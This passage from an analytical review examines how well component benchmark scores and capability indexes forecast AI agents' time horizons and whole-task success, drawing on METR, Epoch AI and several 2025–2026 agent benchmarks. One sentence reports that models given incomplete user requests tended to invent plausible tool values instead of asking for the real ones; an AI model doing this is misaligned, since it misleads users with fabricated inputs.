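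It is less clear that general ability explains the GPQA result. Horizons and GPQA scores both rose over the same years, so each would somewhat predict the other even if they had nothing else in common. This shared rise doesn't improve predictions from a benchmark with results only for recent models, which may be why SWE-bench Verified was such a poor predictor.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the link between scores reflects more than the passage of time. They predicted models' scores on six benchmarks, always fitting on earlier models and testing on later ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they used a model's general performance on the other benchmarks, 10.2 points when they used the amount of computation used in training, and 14.6 points when they used only the release date. But none of the six benchmarks tested agents.

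### Whether the horizon is part of the index

The fit with METR's horizons would mean little if the ability estimate were calculated partly from them. Ho and colleagues don't include METR's horizons in the list of benchmarks in their paper. Epoch AI has been less clear about the public index. In a discussion of correlations that includes METR's horizons, it writes that the index uses "each of these benchmarks as input". But it also explains that it can use only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which would rule out a horizon in minutes.

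The ability estimate is partly based on other whole-task tests. Ho and colleagues' list includes SWE-bench Verified, Terminal Bench, The Agent Company (in which agents do office jobs in a simulated business) and OSWorld (in which they operate a computer). So the R² of 0.85 partly reflects how well some whole-task tests predict another, and it doesn't show that tests of isolated skills would predict as accurately.

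### How precise the forecasts can be

Ho and colleagues' fitted line gives a horizon, in minutes, of

*h* = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

GPT-5's estimated ability of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of 181 minutes, compared with METR's estimate at the time of 138 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated ability of 2.22 corresponds to 37 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 59 minutes.

Errors of this size are consistent with an R² of 0.85. If models' horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 to 138 minutes, an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That is small compared with a thirty-fold range, but among models whose horizons differ by no more than a factor of two, the same error would give an R² below zero.

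Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of ability of one another, which their formula converts to a twofold difference in horizon. Epoch AI estimates that a doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points on the public index when it launched. A forecaster can therefore use the index to distinguish a model with a horizon of minutes from one with a horizon of hours, but ranking the leading models correctly is much harder.

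A small bias in the ability score also produces a large bias in the horizon. Ho and colleagues compared models' abilities on two sets of benchmarks: those that large developers had reported, and might therefore have trained for, and those that none of them had reported. The models' abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this difference small, and it was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it would lengthen a forecast horizon by more than half.

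### Early forecasts of agent scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used general ability to forecast agent scores in 2024, before Epoch built its index. They worked from the results of benchmarks that didn't involve agents. According to Pimpale and colleagues, a single weighted sum of benchmark scores accounted for around 80% of the variation between models in that study, although the forecasts used three such sums.

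In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best models would do on agent benchmarks at the start of 2026. They compared six methods on past data from 38 models. The most accurate method predicted general benchmark performance from the release date, then used that prediction to estimate the score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points for the best models of each period. The second most accurate method replaced general benchmark performance with a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Its error was 9.5 points. Predicting directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points.

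They chose the Elo method for the real forecast because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of security challenges, using a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor. They forecast a success rate on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 of 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds (55% and 85% in their list of contributions). They warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out the gains models were starting to make by reasoning for longer before answering.

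The forecast for the best scaffolds was slightly too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 81%. Respondents to a forecasting survey had expected 88%. The forecast's error of 4 to 6 points after almost a year is smaller than the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' tests on past data. The 81% can't be used to check the 54% forecast, which was for models in the simple scaffold.

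### Forecasts of horizons and what METR measured

Forecasts of time horizons have been less accurate. In December 2025 Epoch used the index to forecast horizons for three new models. According to Mordi, a line that fitted earlier models with an R² of 0.92 gave forecasts of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, on the suite then in use, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its estimate for GPT-5.2 was 6.6 hours, as the *AGI Progress Journal* recorded in February 2026. Each estimate was nearly twice Epoch's forecast.

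The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) may explain some of the error for GPT-5.2, since it also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by about half. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 came from the old suite, so the larger suite can't explain that error. But the interval for that estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so the forecast fell inside it despite being off by almost a factor of two.

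In February 2026, a forecaster on an online forum predicted the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two models released at almost the same time. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, recalculated every model's ability, and fitted a line to the horizons of eight recent models. Readers had guessed 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for Codex. The calculation gave a similar figure for Codex but a far longer horizon for Opus 4.6, mainly because Opus 4.6 scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ranked as the hardest benchmark in the calculation.

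The forecaster suspected that the developers had published the scores that made their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, look more difficult. In the new calculation, Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

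The formula explains why one model could have such a large effect. Solving it for ability gives the benchmark's difficulty plus an amount that depends on the score. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by 0.2 units, the ability it implies for every model that took it falls by the same amount, which halves the horizon on Ho and colleagues' line. A change in one benchmark barely affects the estimate for a model with dozens of results, but Opus 4.6 had only four. Codex had three, and the only benchmark the two models shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

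The revised order was wrong. METR's figures that February, again from the *AGI Progress Journal*, were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for Codex. A correction in March lowered the Opus 4.6 figure to about 12 hours, still well ahead of Codex. The first calculation had ranked the two models correctly, but later data removed the basis for that ranking.

Developers have many more scores than they publish, which should help with prediction. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with additional internal benchmarks and has charted the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, reads the values off that chart and fits them to METR's horizons. The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. The method gave a 50% horizon of 40.3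 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The consultant pointed out in advance that METR could not confirm the forecast for the 50% horizon, because its suite had no tasks that long, and that the 80% horizon would be the real test. METR then published a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", which was consistent with the forecast but also with many others. It published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a little over half of the fit's prediction.

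However, METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the forecast was for the version that Anthropic launched. The consultant noted this in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, which also lowered the forecasts for the launch version to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. So the gap could come from the difference between the versions, the fitted line, or both. An R² above 0.99 on earlier models did not guarantee a close forecast for a model beyond the range of the data.

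Most of these forecasts missed by somewhat less than a factor of two, some too high and some too low. By Ho and colleagues' estimates of progress, the best models' horizons double about every four months, so an error of that size puts a forecast a few months ahead of the trend or behind it. Forecasts this accurate are useful for planning for next year's models, but not for choosing between Opus 4.6 and Codex. The index gave those two models almost equal horizons, while METR found a twofold difference.

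### The part of agent skill that the index misses

A single score for general ability can fit most benchmarks well without capturing what makes a good agent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that remain in the scores after removing general ability. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

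The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, as they should be if it measures general ability. The next one was much smaller and only borderline significant, but its weights formed a clear pattern. The largest positive ones were on tests of agents:

- The Agent Company (0.42)
- OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), both tests of operating a computer
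- Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), in which agents build factories in a video game

The largest negative weights were on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model with a high value is therefore better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than its general ability would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which gave the pattern its name. GPT-5 had the lowest value, although it ranks first for general ability in Ho and colleagues' list of notable models.

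Ho and colleagues found something similar on single benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. So two models with the same index can differ in the skills an agent needs. Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

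Studies disagree on how many abilities underlie the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found a single general one. Most models have results on only some benchmarks, so Epoch's analysis filled in many missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

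Epoch's post also gives two possible explanations for why a single ability seems to account for so much of models' benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

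The difference matters most when forecasting whole-task success on unfamiliar jobs. In the deep world, the company could trust the index even if no developer had trained a model to repair pipelines. In the contingent world, the index would predict success at pipeline repair only if developers had put about as much work into it as into the skills that the benchmarks test. The post treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths. It treats developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

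### Separating the model from its scaffold

The index also has one value per model, but an agent is a model in a scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The odds of success more than tripled without any change in the model's ability.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give the scaffold an ability of its own. In their model, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task is

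*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*M* + *S* − *D*)))

where *M* is the ability of the language model, *S* is the ability of the scaffold, and *D* is the difficulty of the task. A scaffold that is one unit better raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, a 5% chance to about 12%, and a 95% chance to 98%. Because the two abilities are simply added, the formula assumes that a good scaffold multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. It leaves no room for a scaffold that suits one model and hinders another.

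This separation lets Ge and colleagues combine leaderboards that have almost no agents in common. If a model ran in scaffold X on one leaderboard and in scaffold Y on another, both results help to estimate the model's ability. They can also predict results for a combination of model and scaffold that nobody has run, but only if each appears elsewhere in their data. They exclude agents that use several models.

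They also predict the difficulty of new tasks. For each coding task, they have the problem statement, the correct solution, the tests that grade the agent's work, and the state of the code. They turn these into numbers in two ways. One is to take a language model's internal representation of the text. The other is to have a language model rate the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. They then fit a regression to predict difficulty from these numbers. Running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so a benchmark designer could save money by estimating difficulty before testing any agents.

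Ge and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks for coding agents, hiding some tasks from the regression and predicting which agents would solve them. On all four, predictions using either kind of information were more accurate than a baseline that assigned each agent its average success rate on every task. Combining the two helped a little more. A time horizon can't predict which individual tasks an agent will solve. GPT-5, for example, had uneven results on tasks near its own horizon.

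They measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. The company could use such predictions to decide which broken pipelines to give an agent first, but it would have to check the percentages against actual repairs before relying on them.

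## The view that separate skills do not add up to finished tasks

Model A's component scores averaged 96%, but it repaired only 45 of the 100 pipelines, possibly because the tests left out the skills that decided the outcome. Nobody tested whether model A would check older files without being told to, retain what it found in step 3 until step 5, or keep working until the totals matched. If differences between models in those skills have little to do with differences in the tested ones, component scores are a poor guide to finished pipelines, whatever formula a forecaster uses.

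Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) give the broadest statement of this view in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorted more than sixty named kinds of error into six groups: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the benchmarks themselves. They conclude that competence in sub-skills "does not reliably compose" into finished tasks.

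Albayaydh and colleagues selected papers that analysed failures or questioned a benchmark's validity and left out papers that reported only scores, so their review can't show how often component scores predict well. They also write that an agent's chance of an error-free run falls faster with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict, but in Kwa and colleagues' data, success falls more slowly than a constant rate would predict. Still, the review covers most of the skills that the argument relies on.

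### Knowing both facts but not the answer

The idea is older than today's agents. In 2022, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in how models answer questions that combine facts. For example, to say which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the singer Adele was born, a model needs to know that she was born in 1988 and that Seoul hosted the 1988 Games. The gap is the share of such questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it gives both facts correctly when asked for them separately.

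This design is useful because the product rule can't explain the failures. A model that gets both facts right has passed both steps, so the rule would predict success every time. Any shortfall must come from combining the facts, or from recalling them less well inside a longer question. Albayaydh and colleagues report that making models larger does not by itself close the gap.

Current models can get around this because they usually reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written down "1988", it only has to recall where the 1988 Games were held. An agent repairing a pipeline can also write down what it finds in the logs, but it first has to identify which facts it needs. It may have learned that suppliers rename fields and how to rewrite a conversion script, yet still spend the whole run looking for a fault in the database.

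### Planning

In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, agents must plan a multi-day trip that meets many constraints at once, such as a budget. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. According to Albayaydh and colleagues' account of the benchmark's error analysis, agents failed because they lost sight of the overall task while working on part of it, did not look up information when they needed it, and lost track of which constraints their plan already met.

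A success rate as low as 0.6% can result from multiplication alone, even if meeting some constraints doesn't make the others harder to meet. Suppose a plan has to meet ten constraints, and an agent meets each of them 60% of the time, independently of the others. The agent will produce a valid plan 0.6% of the time. The observed 0.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that success on single constraints fails to predict success on all of them.

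Later systems did much better. Albayaydh and colleagues report about 10% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and about 65% for the best set-up that used external programs to check the plans. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the difference suggests that much of what the models lacked was a reliable way to check their own work.

These models are old, but the review also describes a newer result that suggests the same thing. A 2026 study gave ten leading agents more computation on a general-purpose benchmark, either by letting them reason for longer or by letting them make several attempts and choose one. Neither method reliably improved their results, partly because the agents often could not tell which of their attempts had solved the task.

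### Tool use

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is useful for comparing component tests with whole tasks because it contains both a component test and something closer to a whole task. In the single-turn part, a model gets a request and descriptions of some functions and must write the correct call. The grader splits the call into its function name and arguments and checks them against the accepted answers.

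In the multi-turn part, the model's function calls change the state of a simulated system during a conversation, so a later call may depend on an earlier one. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists 800 of these tasks in four groups of 200. One group is ordinary. In the other three, the context is very long, a function the model needs is missing, or the user has left out information that the call requires.

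Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excelled at single-turn function calls, but that memory, decision-making in changing circumstances, and reasoning over long tasks remained open problems.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for four models run in one shared scaffold. It also includes τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. The single-turn scores are for the leaderboard's "non-live" set, which excludes user-contributed requests.

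| Model | Single-turn calls | Multi-turn tasks | τ²-bench, retail | τ²-bench, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.1 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.4 | 59.4 | 33.3 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.8 | 26.3 | 45.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 27.3 | 59.6 | 79.9 |

Every model scored lower on the multi-turn tasks than on single calls, by 22 to 49 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to the scaffold, which stopped agents after 20 steps. GPT-5-mini averaged 19.2 steps on the multi-turn tasks, so it must have reached the limit on many of them.

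Developers can also train a model specifically for this kind of test. *Close the Loop* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic conversations with tools scored 61.7 overall on version 3 of the leaderboard, compared with 60.4 for GPT-5.2. Someone choosing an agent by this score alone would pick the small model over one of OpenAI's flagship models. That might be the right choice for jobs that are mostly function calls, but the score can't show whether the training also helps with finding out why a sales report is empty.

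### Web use

Early tests of web agents mostly used recordings. Mind2Web, from 2023, shows a model a page that a person visited, and the model must predict the person's next action. A whole task counts as a success only if the model gets every action right. But if the model clicks the wrong link, the next question still shows the page that the right link led to, so the model never has to recover from a mistake. The scoring can also be too strict, because the recording contains one way of doing the task and a website often offers several.

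In later benchmarks, agents act on working websites and the benchmark checks the result. On WebArena, which uses functioning copies of sites, success rose from about 14% at its introduction to 61.7% around eighteen months later, with the later score coming from one specialised scaffold. People succeed on about 78% of the tasks. On WebVoyager, which uses real websites, agents now complete between 57% and 90% of the tasks that are still possible, according to an industry source. Albayaydh and colleagues, who collected these results, count short web tasks among the areas where agents have really improved.

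So agents can evidently turn web skills into finished tasks when the tasks are short, but the review reports worse results for longer sessions. In one 2025 study, agents completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions. The information they needed was still in the model's context. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal and repeated actions that didn't help.

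### Coding

By the end of 2025, the best agents were completing about four in five of the short fixes in SWE-bench Verified. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 46 much longer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Many resemble the broken sales pipeline, in that the agent has to diagnose and repair a project the researchers have deliberately damaged, such as a program that finds extreme weather in climate records. Hidden tests then run the repaired program on harder inputs, some with renamed fields or missing values.

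Each task has several graded subtasks, and the agent's score is their weighted average, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if the score is at least 0.95. They tested 17 models, nearly all in the same scaffold and generally with a 90-minute limit. The best, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each, and the average across models was 6.4%. When the researchers required a perfect score, Grok 4.5's solve rate fell to 19.6% and ten of the 17 models solved no tasks.

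Most of the failed runs made some progress. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Of those 491, 90 were near misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95.

Li and colleagues also recorded how 660 failed runs ended. Their scores imply 732 failures, so this breakdown seems to leave some out. In 79% of the 660, the agent was still working when time ran out. Most of these runs would not have finished with a few more minutes, since the average score of each model's timed-out runs was between 0.10 and 0.35. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself. Fourteen of those runs scored at least 0.75, so the agent had done most of the work and wrongly judged that it was finished.

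Seven of these fourteen false finishes were on a single legal task, each by a different model. The models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. They may all have overlooked the same thing, or the hidden tests may have required something that the instructions did not make clear.

Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is completing long tasks, and that getting individual actions right matters less. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they never tested the agents on each subtask separately, from a clean starting point. The low scores also result partly from how the researchers made and selected the tasks. They repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on draft tasks, adjusted them until they were hard but still solvable in principle, and kept 46 of 120 candidates.

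### What component tests leave out

People who hold this view usually give two kinds of explanation. One is that a long job needs skills that no component test covers, especially choosing what to do next, keeping track of what has happened, and knowing when the work is done. The timeouts and false finishes in Li and colleagues' runs fit this explanation. So does a 2025 study, described in the review, in which coding agents increasingly reread files they had already processed and repeated failed tool calls as conversations got longer.

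Zhu and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the uncovered skills matter. They had a language model sort the failures of their four models across all their benchmarks. For GPT-5-mini, faulty tool calls accounted for 13% of failures, reasoning errors for 49%, and running out of steps for 32%. For Qwen3-235B, faulty tool calls accounted for 14% and reasoning errors for 72%. Better function calling would therefore have prevented at most about one failure in seven for either model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, 38% of failures were outputs that the scaffold could not read, a problem that a test of function calling might well catch.

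The other cause is that inputs are cleaner in the test than in the job. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks with realistic tools and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510, or about 14%, were error messages. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has a 95% chance of getting at least one error message, if errors are spread evenly. Some of the messages may have been responses to the agents' own faulty calls, but an agent has to deal with errors whatever their origin. A component test that gives the model correct inputs doesn't measure whether it can.

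Users also provide messy inputs when they leave things out, change their minds, or interrupt. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a test in which users' requests lacked information that a tool required. Models tended to make up a plausible value when they should have asked for the real one. In the pipeline, an agent could similarly guess the new date format after seeing one file, without checking whether 03/04 is in March or April.

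Component tests can still be useful. Researchers can include error messages and incomplete requests in them, and Dong and colleagues injected such faults into their training environments. Researchers can also test whether a model recognises unfinished work by showing it a database with duplicate sales. Skills that exist only in a long run, such as remembering after two hours why an earlier attempt failed, are harder to isolate. If these skills matter most, a useful component test would have to be nearly as long as the job itself.

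### Whether the scores fail to predict

Component scores can predict whole-task success well even when models score much lower on whole tasks. If every model scores exactly 65 points lower because whole tasks are harder, subtracting 65 from a model's component score still gives its whole-task score.

Much of the evidence for this view has that weakness. TravelPlanner compares single constraints with complete plans, which are harder by definition. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench means comparing different tasks with different time limits. Albayaydh and colleagues cite the Berkeley leaderboard as showing that strong single-turn accuracy "does not predict" success on multi-turn tasks. But Patil and colleagues report in their summary that models are good at single-turn tasks and have trouble with multi-turn ones, which could be true even if the two scores rose and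 fell together.

A change in ranking, where the model with the better component score finishes fewer whole tasks, would be more convincing evidence. So would a comparison that keeps the model, the tasks and the steps the same and changes only whether the model must carry out the whole chain.

### Changes in ranking

In the results of Zhu and colleagues, the four models rank in exactly the opposite order on τ²-bench's retail tasks from their order on single-turn function calls. Gemini 3 Flash drops from first on single calls to last on retail, while GPT-5-mini rises from last to first. The models rank in the same reversed order on the older τ-bench retail tasks. A company that used the single-turn scores to choose a customer-service agent would have picked the model that did worst on the retail tasks.

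With only four models, however, one reversal is weak evidence. There are 24 ways to rank four models, so two unrelated benchmarks would produce exactly opposite orders about 4% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues report enough scores for anyone to find an unusual pair. Other pairs from the same table agree quite well. The top two models on single calls are also the top two on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, though in reverse order, and Gemini 3 Flash comes first on the airline tasks of both τ-bench and τ²-bench.

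A bigger worry is that the retail ranking may depend on the scaffold. When Zhu and colleagues moved τ-bench's retail tasks from the original scaffold to their own, GPT-4o fell from 61% to 29%, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20% to 56%. The change reversed the order of the two models on the same tasks that produced the striking result. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each model suits the scaffold more than how well it would serve customers.

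*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) offers some evidence against this view. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored highest in its comparison on both parts of the Berkeley leaderboard, with 84.9% on single-turn calls and 56.3% on multi-turn tasks. The same training apparently improved both, or at least did not improve one while worsening the other. One model that leads on both tests can't establish a correlation, but it is not what one would expect if the two skills were unrelated.

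Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench between how much of a task a model completes on average and how often it finishes one. That is almost the same as the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between different benchmarks, even though both measures in Li and colleagues' comparison come from the same runs. Kimi K2.6, for example, solved no task but had five near misses, one with a score of 0.94.

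So a model that makes more progress does not always finish more tasks. But the ranking is limited evidence, because many models tied at one, two or three solved tasks, and a difference of one task could easily be luck. The subtask scores are also not component scores, because the agent has to reach each subtask through its own earlier work.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this view directly. The researchers, who work at the business communications company Dialpad, used 84 customer-support conversations that language models had generated and checked. They tested four models before and after training each one further on similar conversations.

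In the component test, the model gets the correct history up to some point in a conversation and has to produce the next reply or tool call. A language model judges whether that turn is right. The model then goes through the same conversations again, continuing from its own earlier turns. A program plays the user and returns the result of each tool call. If a call is wrong, the model gets an error message and up to two more tries. Of the 84 conversations, 77 need tools.

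| Model | Turns judged right, before → after training | Tool calls exactly right, before → after | Tool conversations completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.1% → 54.6% | 5.4% → 18.1% | 0 → 8 of 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% → 50.7% | 3.6% → 13.9% | 0 → 3 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.5% → 44.5% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0 → 0 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.1% → 41.1% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 0 → 0 of 77 |

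Training raised the share of turns judged right by 17 to 22 points in every model, but the two Gemma models still completed no tasks. No model succeeded under a stricter check, in which a language model judged whether the user's goal had been met without any policy violation or tool error. Laskar and colleagues conclude that single-turn scores are not a reliable proxy for success on whole conversations.

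This result shows that a model can get 55% of its turns right without completing half of its conversations, but it is weaker evidence against the product rule. The median conversation has six turns by the agent. At 54.6% per turn, the rule predicts that Qwen3-14B will get all six right about 2.6% of the time, or in about two of 77 conversations. For the four trained models together, it predicts about four successes, and the strict judge found none. The shortfall is small, and the judge may have held whole conversations to a higher standard than single turns.

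The rule even underestimates how many tool conversations are completed. The 77 conversations contain 166 tool calls, or about two each. Qwen3-14B got 18.1% of its calls exactly right, so the rule predicts about two completed conversations, but the model completed eight. The extra tries probably helped, and conversations that need only one call are easier to complete than the average of two calls suggests.

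The order of the trained models' component scores also matched the order of their completion rates. The model with the most correct turns completed the most conversations, and the next best came second. The average over all turns was misleading because 376 of the 542 turns were plain text replies, which training improved a great deal. The share of exact tool calls would have been a much better guide, since it rose in the two models that began to complete conversations and stayed near zero in the two that did not.

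Laskar and colleagues tested small models that were bad at tool calls, in one company's domain, and their replay could reject a valid call that differed from the expected one. A similar experiment with models that get 95% of calls right would be far more informative, because the product rule would then predict that many conversations succeed, and a failure to combine skills would be easier to detect.

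The web study that placed the same short tasks after a long history comes closer to this. Success fell from 40–50% to below 10%, and harder tasks can't be the reason because the tasks were the same. A score from a clean start can therefore greatly overestimate how well an agent will do late in a long session. The drop alone doesn't show whether the agents that were best at the short versions were also best at the long ones.

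## Do failures at different steps occur independently?

The product rule assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Its forecast is too low if failures cluster on the same few jobs, and too high if steps are harder in a chain than in a separate test. A success rate on whole chains reflects the two effects combined.

### When success rates differ between jobs

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent passes 94.9% of steps on average. The product rule predicts that it will finish 35% of its jobs (0.949^20).

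Now suppose the agent never fails on half of the jobs and passes each step 89.8% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 94.9%, and a component test with steps from both kinds of job would give that score. But the agent finishes every job of the first kind and 12% of the second, or 56% overall. Failures at different steps are still independent within each kind of job, but the forecast is wrong because it applies one average to both kinds.

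This error always has the same sign. If the per-step success rate *p* varies between jobs, then for a chain of *n* steps

average of *p*^*n* ≥ (average of *p*)^*n*

The two sides are equal only if every job has the same *p* or the chain has one step. The gap widens as the chain gets longer. The agent in the example finishes 90.3% of two-step jobs, against a forecast of 90.1%. It finishes 50% of 100-step jobs, against a forecast of 0.5%.

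Differences between the steps of one job have the opposite effect. Suppose every job has 18 steps that the agent never fails and two that it passes 49% of the time each. The average is again 94.9%, but the agent finishes only 24% of its jobs. A forecaster can avoid this second error by multiplying the separate step scores instead of using their average. To avoid the first error, the forecaster needs separate scores for each kind of job and a way to tell the kinds apart.

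### Chains built from tested subtasks

The most direct test so far is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). The team generated 13 simulated services, called worlds, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data transfer has failed because an access token has expired. The agent has to get a new token, fetch the latest reading, and report it with its reference number.

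Agents attempt the 241 subtasks one at a time and also in 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. Each chain starts from the world's original state, and its instruction gives one overall goal, centred on the last subtask. A run passes if the simulated service is in the right state, there is evidence that the agent got certain values from the right calls, and the agent's final answer matches the reference field by field. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models in the same simple scaffold, with five attempts at each task.

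The models passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks and 74.4% on chains of 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues calculated the product rule's forecast by multiplying each model's success rates on the single subtasks of each world. For chains of two, the forecast and the result were both about 84%, although large errors for individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the forecast was 41.4%, 33 points below the actual result.

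They multiplied separately for each model and world, so differences in overall model strength or world difficulty can't explain the gap. Raising the overall 92.9% to the 20th power would have given a cruder forecast of only 23%.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. One is that failures cluster, since a model that completes the early subtasks in a world tends to complete the later ones. The other is that the grader checks only the last of the 20 subtasks and any earlier ones that later work depends on, and the designers deliberately included few such dependencies. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask.

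The second explanation could account for the whole gap. A forecast of 41.4% for 20 subtasks implies a success rate of about 95.7% on each. If passing a chain took only seven such subtasks, the models would pass 74% of chains even with independent failures, which is almost exactly what they achieved. So the result shows that multiplying 20 subtask scores gives a bad forecast for these chains, but not that failures on the necessary subtasks are correlated. To establish a correlation, researchers would have to check every subtask within the same run.

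The number of worlds is also small. The comparison uses nine of the eleven that have all 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues left out the other two because no model passed their 20-subtask chains. All 19 models failed 18 of the 226 chains in all 95 attempts, and 17 of those 18 chains belong to the two excluded worlds. A reference solution passes each of the 18, but the grader checks intermediate steps that the short instruction doesn't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions or the models caused the failures.

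Leaving out chains because every model failed them raises the observed success rate. Including the two worlds lowers it to 60.9%, but doesn't remove the gap between the observed rate and the forecast. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, like the agent in the example, so the product rule predicts 35% for it on 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7% of its runs on those chains, even with both unsolved worlds counted as failures. The 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but all of it is above the forecast.

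Most of the failures came from two of the nine remaining worlds. Of 855 runs on 20-subtask chains, 219 failed. In 169 of those (77%), the agent brought the service to the correct final state but got the final answer wrong, for example by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. All but two of these 169 runs were in the same two worlds, where models passed 4 of 95 and 17 of 95 runs. In the other seven worlds they passed 615 of 665 runs (92%), about the same rate as on single subtasks.

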